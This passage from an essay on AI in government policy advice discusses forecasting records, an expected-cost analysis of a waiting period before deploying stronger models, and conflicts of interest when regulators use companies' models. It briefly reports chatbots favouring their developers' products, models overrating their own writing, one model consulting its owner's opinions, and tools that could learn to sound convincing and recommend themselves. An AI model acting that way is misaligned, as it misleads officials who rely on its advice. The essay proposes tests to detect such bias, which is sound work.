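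People have an incentive not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people lost others' trust by admitting they had used it. An interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Because disclosure can be embarrassing, a rule that requires it of officials needs some way to catch those who don't comply. Deloitte's internal rule evidently lacked one.

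Logged prompts would provide that, at least on government systems. Xavier recommends several layers of protection, including logging, rights to review and override AI advice, and conditions agreed in advance that would automatically suspend a system, but the article does not test them. Some indirect evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but a drop that large suggests that researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the results. In the same way, a ministry could record its question, and the estimate that would change its choice, before anyone consults a model, though officials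 could still try the question on their own phones first.

A second model could argue the other side. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. Two models argued for different answers, and human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The conditions were favourable, because each question had a right answer and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Policy disputes have neither advantage, and two similar models may overlook the same consideration. Still, an opposing brief costs almost nothing and might have suggested that West Midlands Police ring Athens or Copenhagen.

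The force could have thought of that on its own if it had wanted to, so it matters a great deal who asks for the opposing case. People outside the government found the invented sources in the American, Australian and South African documents, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. When a government publishes the evidence behind a policy, with its references, people with a reason to look for mistakes can check it. Confidential advice to ministers has no such readers, so invented sources and one-sided briefs could be just as common there without showing up in the public record.

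### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials use AI advice selectively and symbolically, as they used earlier analysis | Borne out in a few cases, frequency unknown |
| Every side of a dispute produces more analysis, and the dispute doesn't shrink | Undecided |
| Departments that share an AI system start to describe problems in the same way | Undecided |

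The West Midlands Police case is the best evidence of selective use, because inspectors could compare the evidence the force sought with the evidence it ignored. The American grant notices are the best candidate for symbolic use, if Crosscheck's inference is right. Most of the other cases are weaker evidence of misuse. An invented source shows that nobody looked it up, but a tired official who hadn't already made a decision could also have missed it. These are also only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how often officials use AI advice well.

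The teen pregnancy case also gives some support to the prediction that requirements mostly produce paperwork. Congress required evidence, and the department apparently complied only in form. But the requirement was for evidence rather than AI analysis, and it did have an effect once a court enforced it.

AI has made it easier to produce arguments in a dispute. By late 2025 a British service called Objector was offering residents AI-written objections to planning applications. But nobody seems to have measured whether the two sides' estimates in any dispute have moved closer together.

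The evidence on shared descriptions comes from fiction writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that readers liked better but resembled one another more. Ministries could run a similar comparison using briefings they already hold from before and after they adopted a common system.

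## Effects on decisions about AI itself

Governments also need advice about AI itself, including which systems to regulate, how strictly to regulate them, and whether to slow the technology down. Mistakes could be unusually harmful because AI changes faster than laws do and because officials may be taking advice from AI systems made by the companies they regulate.

### The analysis behind two AI laws

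The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system, and preferred binding rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, with voluntary codes for the rest. Its review board rejected the first draft of the assessment and passed a heavily revised one. But the Commission had proposed much the same approach in a policy paper in February 2020, so the comparison probably didn't determine the choice.

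The assessment's best-known figures are about costs. For a high-risk system selling for about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price. It described the benefits mostly in words. Andrea Renda, who had earlier found large gaps in the Commission's assessments, co-wrote the study behind the cost figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used that study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Renda and his colleagues replied that the think tank had misread their numbers.

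Neither side was arguing about general-purpose models, which soon mattered most, and the 2021 assessment had not compared options for them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament and member states added rules for these models, with the strictest for those trained using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold may become outdated, though the Act lets the Commission change it. Xavier points out that much recent progress comes from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a rule tied only to the scale of training will miss some of that progress.

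California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024, partly because no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI had informed it. He also asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Newsom signed a law with all three in September 2025. This looks like instrumental use, and it took only a year. But the request for analysis also gave Newsom a respectable reason to reject a bill that much of the industry opposed, and the experts did their work after he had rejected the strictest option.

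### How forecasts of AI did

Anyone regulating AI has to guess what it will be able to do when the rules take effect. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

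| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
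| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most people's forecasts for the two tests were lower than Todd's, so the typical miss was larger. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also projected test scores by adding points instead of multiplying. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%.

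Superforecasters may still be useful on AI despite these misses. Most of the misses have a common cause, since anyone who underestimated the speed-up would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so they are closer to one large error than to five separate ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a better result for a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. That group's one bad miss was on a cybersecurity test, where its forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

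A government that had planned around the superforecasters' median would still have been late. A better plan would account for what each kind of mistake costs. If preparing a rule early costs $10 million, and having no rule when the technology arrives costs $200 million, preparing early has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of early arrival is above 5%. The median forecast doesn't give that chance, so officials have to ask for the whole range.

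They could also give more weight to people whose past predictions were right. Todd thinks that anyone who assumed company leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have been fairly accurate. But those leaders benefit from high expectations when they raise money, and may benefit from low ones when a regulator is deciding how strict to be, so their predictions could become less reliable once governments use them to write rules.

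AI systems may soon take over much of this forecasting. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to produce a forecast. It is still uncertain how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and policy depends mostly on questions of this kind.

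### A waiting period, worked through

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for American legislation to slow AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of his proposals would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each AI system builds a better successor before people understand the current one. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

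*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one month. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make the wait compulsory. Apart from those two delays, every number in this example is invented:

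- A much stronger model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous hidden fault, and half of the faults that nobody finds lead to a disaster. Without a wait, the chance of disaster is therefore 5%.
- Testers find 5% of the faults in 14 days and 20% in 60 days.
- A disaster costs $40 trillion, about a third of the world's yearly output.
- Each month of delay costs $75 billion. Of this, $50 billion is for benefits that arrive later, and $25 billion is for the extra chance that a less careful rival gets ahead.

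With no wait, the expected cost is 5% of $40 trillion, or $2 trillion. The 60-day wait lowers the chance of disaster to 4%, which reduces the expected cost of disaster to $1.6 trillion, but four months of delay adds $0.3 trillion, for a total of $1.9 trillion.

As with the flood wall, revision produces a better option. The agency could require a 14-day wait and extend it to 60 days only if the early tests look worrying. Suppose it extends the wait for a quarter of models, and this catches three quarters of the faults that a 60-day wait for every model would catch. The average delay is then 1.75 months, and the total is $1,831 billion.

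| Expected cost, $ billion | Disaster costs $20 trillion | $40 trillion | $80 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 14 days | 1,025 | 1,975 | 3,875 |
| 60 days | 1,100 | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| 14 days, extended after worrying tests | 981 | 1,831 | 3,531 |

The flexible wait is best if a disaster costs between about $17.5 trillion and $67.5 trillion. Below that range, it is best not to wait, and above it, the full 60-day wait is best. The fixed 14-day wait is never best with these numbers, though it could be a sensible trial.

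An AI advisor could help with some of these inputs much more than others:

| Input | What an AI advisor could add |
|---|---|
| Delay caused by the wait | A lot: it could rerun the estimates under many assumptions |
| Share of faults that testers find in time | A lot, if companies hand over their testing records |
| Chance of a dangerous fault | A little, since there are few comparable cases |
| A rival country's response | Some: past negotiations and intelligence, but no reliable probability |
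| Cost of a disaster compared with the cost of delay | Facts about the consequences, but the weights are value judgments |

The share of faults found in time deserves more attention than it gets. For a disaster costing $40 trillion, the 60-day wait is better than no wait only if testers find more than 15% of the faults. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that stronger models will have more problems that short tests miss, such as those that emerge when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time. Companies already know roughly how long it took them to find the faults in their past models, so a government with the power to ask for this information could get useful evidence within weeks.

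The estimates of delay are less solid than they look. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock's figure is similar, but both estimates come from a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group has a good record so far, however. By its own reckoning, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario AI 2027, which seemed extreme in 2025.

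These critics think the delay is too short. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that the delay would add far less time than that. Lifland thinks the world needs many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day version to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

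In the example, a shorter delay is better because the only benefit comes from testing and every month costs money. The critics assume that safety researchers would make good use of the time. If a month of their work cut the chance of disaster by more than about 4% of its current level, delay would be worthwhile even without testing, and a longer delay would be better than a shorter one. Much of the argument over pacing depends on how much a month of safety research would reduce the risk, which neither side has measured.

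The rival's response may matter as much as the Soviet response did in McNamara's missile defence study. The example assumes that the rival keeps going at full speed. If an American wait persuaded China to wait too, the $100 billion charge for the rival could become a gain of similar size, and the 60-day wait would cost $1,700 billion instead of $1,900 billion. Lifland would go further and pause research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers worries about China by saying the United States has other ways to slow it down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

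Deciding how much weight to give each outcome is harder to delegate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On that view, a four-month delay would lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born after a catastrophe would value the loss from one at far more than $80 trillion. An AI system can work out what follows from either position, but if it recommends only "60 days", it has chosen between them without disclosing the choice.

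### Regulators that use AI less than the companies do

AI companies are probably far ahead of their regulators in using AI, though direct comparisons are scarce. British officials with Copilot used it about once a day in late 2024. By November 2026 the evaluator METR was publishing an assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Outdated and insecure technology is also widespread in the British public sector, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The committee complained that inflated claims, such as £45 billion a year in savings from digitisation, confuse and demoralise civil servants.

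AI companies' advantage over regulators could grow. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong analytical tools quickly. AI companies have that computing power and can use their best models before anyone else. In a dispute over a rule, a company could test a hundred versions of its case overnight, while the regulator might struggle to find staff to review even one.

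Amodei's waiting period would leave this advantage in place, because it bars a company from using a new model to build better models but not from using it to draft a response to the regulator. The version annawang proposes would block all internal use except safety testing. A government could also ask for access to the new model from the first day of the wait, though its staff would need to know how to use it.

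Regulators do have some advantages, however. An AI regulator that could block a release, much as the White House can hold up agencies' rules, could make companies prove that a model is safe, and the regulator would not have to match their analysis. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could study a company's models using the company's own tools. This would narrow the gap between the regulator's analysis and the company's, but the evaluators would then depend on the company for their analysis as well as their evidence.

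### Decisions that come before the analysis

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Five years is not unusual for a large European law, but it is a long time in a field where a respected forecasting panel's prediction about a benchmark can prove three years off within 18 months.

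Some people think the most important decisions are much closer. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and argues that governments or companies may have to impose a pause or a strict slowdown within six to twelve months. He may well be wrong about the date, but if he is even roughly right, the slow change in official thinking that Weiss described would come too late to help. Ordinary review would also be too slow, since White House review of a regulation averaged 56 days in 2006 and would use up nearly all of a 60-day wait.

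Faster analysis alone would not solve this, because officials also need time to read it, argue about it and reach agreement. They can act early and risk locking in a weak rule, or wait for better evidence and risk the harm coming first. Xavier calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". The article recommends policies that would still work whether progress slowed, continued or accelerated.

A wait that applies only to much stronger models does fairly well on that test. The rule imposes little burden if progress slows, because few models qualify, and it applies more often if progress speeds up, without a new law. New York's fire chiefs had a similar advantage on September 11, 2001, when they could use a program that was already part of their routine.

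The weak point is the decision about which models count as much stronger. The company will be the first to know whether a new model qualifies, and it has a reason to say the improvement is small. annawang suggests a penalty for companies that claim a model isn't covered and turn out to be wrong. The penalty would have to exceed the value of a few weeks' head start, which could be enormous.

### Advice from the companies' own models

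The British government's Humphrey tools use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three companies that any serious AI law would affect. A critic quoted in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* argued that the government can't regulate such companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings as rapidly as possible". Relying on these companies could be a problem even if their models' advice is fair, because a department that drafts, searches and summarises with one company's model has more to lose if that company withdraws it in response to a new rule.

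Foreign governments can also cut off access to AI models. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reports that an American order suspending access to two new Claude models in June raised concerns about Britain's reliance on American technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July, members of Parliament cited that order and later limits on OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies". The Commons committee had already found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology suppliers.

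So far there is only indirect evidence on whether the advice itself favours the companies. In 2025 Esben Kran and colleagues used 660 prompts to test chatbots from five companies for manipulative behaviour, and found that some favoured their developers' products. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own writing above text that people judge equally good. A regulator that used Claude to mark a safety report written by Claude might therefore be too generous, without anyone intending it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects. The company said it had changed the instructions that led to this.

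None of these tests was about regulation, but such a test would be easy to run. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes checking whether a model behaves differently on questions that are alike except in how they affect its developer's interests. A tester could describe the same accident many times, naming the model's maker half the time and another company the other half, and ask each time whether the company should be liable. The test would take a few hours, and with 400 prompts of each kind it would usually detect a bias that raised the share of either answer from 50% to 60%.

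Swapping one AI company's name for another would not reveal a bias that all the companies share. For example, they may all prefer light liability rules. A model that favored such rules would then give the same answer whichever company was named, and a competitor's model would agree with it. To find a shared bias, testers could vary the industry and check whether a model is stricter about drug companies or airlines than about AI companies in similar circumstances.

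Companies sometimes want stricter rules, too. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking self-serving regulation. An official who asks Claude about the waiting period is using a product of the company that proposed it, while ChatGPT comes from a competitor that would also have to wait. There is no evidence that either model slants its answer, but officials who don't test for bias will have trouble persuading the losing side that the advice was fair.

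### The case for building better advisors early

Forethought, a research organisation, argues for starting now to build AI tools that help people work out what is true. It says that two years ago such tools were limited mostly by the quality of the models, but today the limit is more often that nobody has put in the work to build them. Once AI can do that work, the limits will be computing power, trust, and the difficulty of checking the answers. People may keep using the tools they adopt first even after better ones appear, so it matters who builds the first ones.

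Some of the preparation also can't be hurried later. For example, collecting records of good human judgment takes people's time, even if AI speeds up everything else. Forethought noted in 2024 that people may support a new method more readily early on, while they still expect its results to match their views. A government and its opposition could probably agree today on how to measure the share of faults that testers find, but they would find it harder after the first result had helped one side.

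Forethought's 2024 paper suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions, or check whether other departments' AI work was honest. It also proposes that organisations with different political loyalties verify the main systems, and that governments, companies and opposition parties get powerful tools at about the same time so that they can check one another. The agency would help with the conflict of interest because it could test models it didn't build. But it would still depend on the companies for access and on politicians not to interfere, and presidents have interfered with cost-benefit analysis.

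Nobody learns for decades whether policy advice was right. One technical proposal to address this is to train models only on text written before a certain date and ask them what came next. A model trained only on text from before 1972 could forecast the results of New York's fire company closings, and researchers could compare its forecast with the records. The comparison couldn't show what would have happened if the city had kept the companies open, and later knowledge might leak into the training text. But a minister would learn more about a model from even a rough score on hundreds of old decisions than from a checklist.

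Forethought raises serious objections to its own plan. Where nobody can check the answers, developers may end up training a tool to sound convincing instead of being right, and its users would not notice. A mediocre or slanted tool could win people's trust early and keep it, partly by recommending itself. People who rely on such tools may get worse at reasoning without them. Forethought answers the objection about early trust by arguing that some tool will win that trust first anyway, so careful builders shouldn't hold back. It also suggests that smaller public-interest groups concentrate on testing the tools that others build, because the organisations with the most computing power often don't have the best incentives.

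Another objection is that officials may not use better advice, just as they made little use of the American intelligence agencies' crowd forecasts. Forethought hopes to avoid this by giving officials early versions of AI advisors and letting a public record of accuracy build trust. But the crowd forecasts also had a good record, and that did little to get them used. Regulators would be more likely to use an AI advisor if a specific decision required its answer. For example, the agency running a waiting period would have to decide by the fourteenth day whether to extend it.
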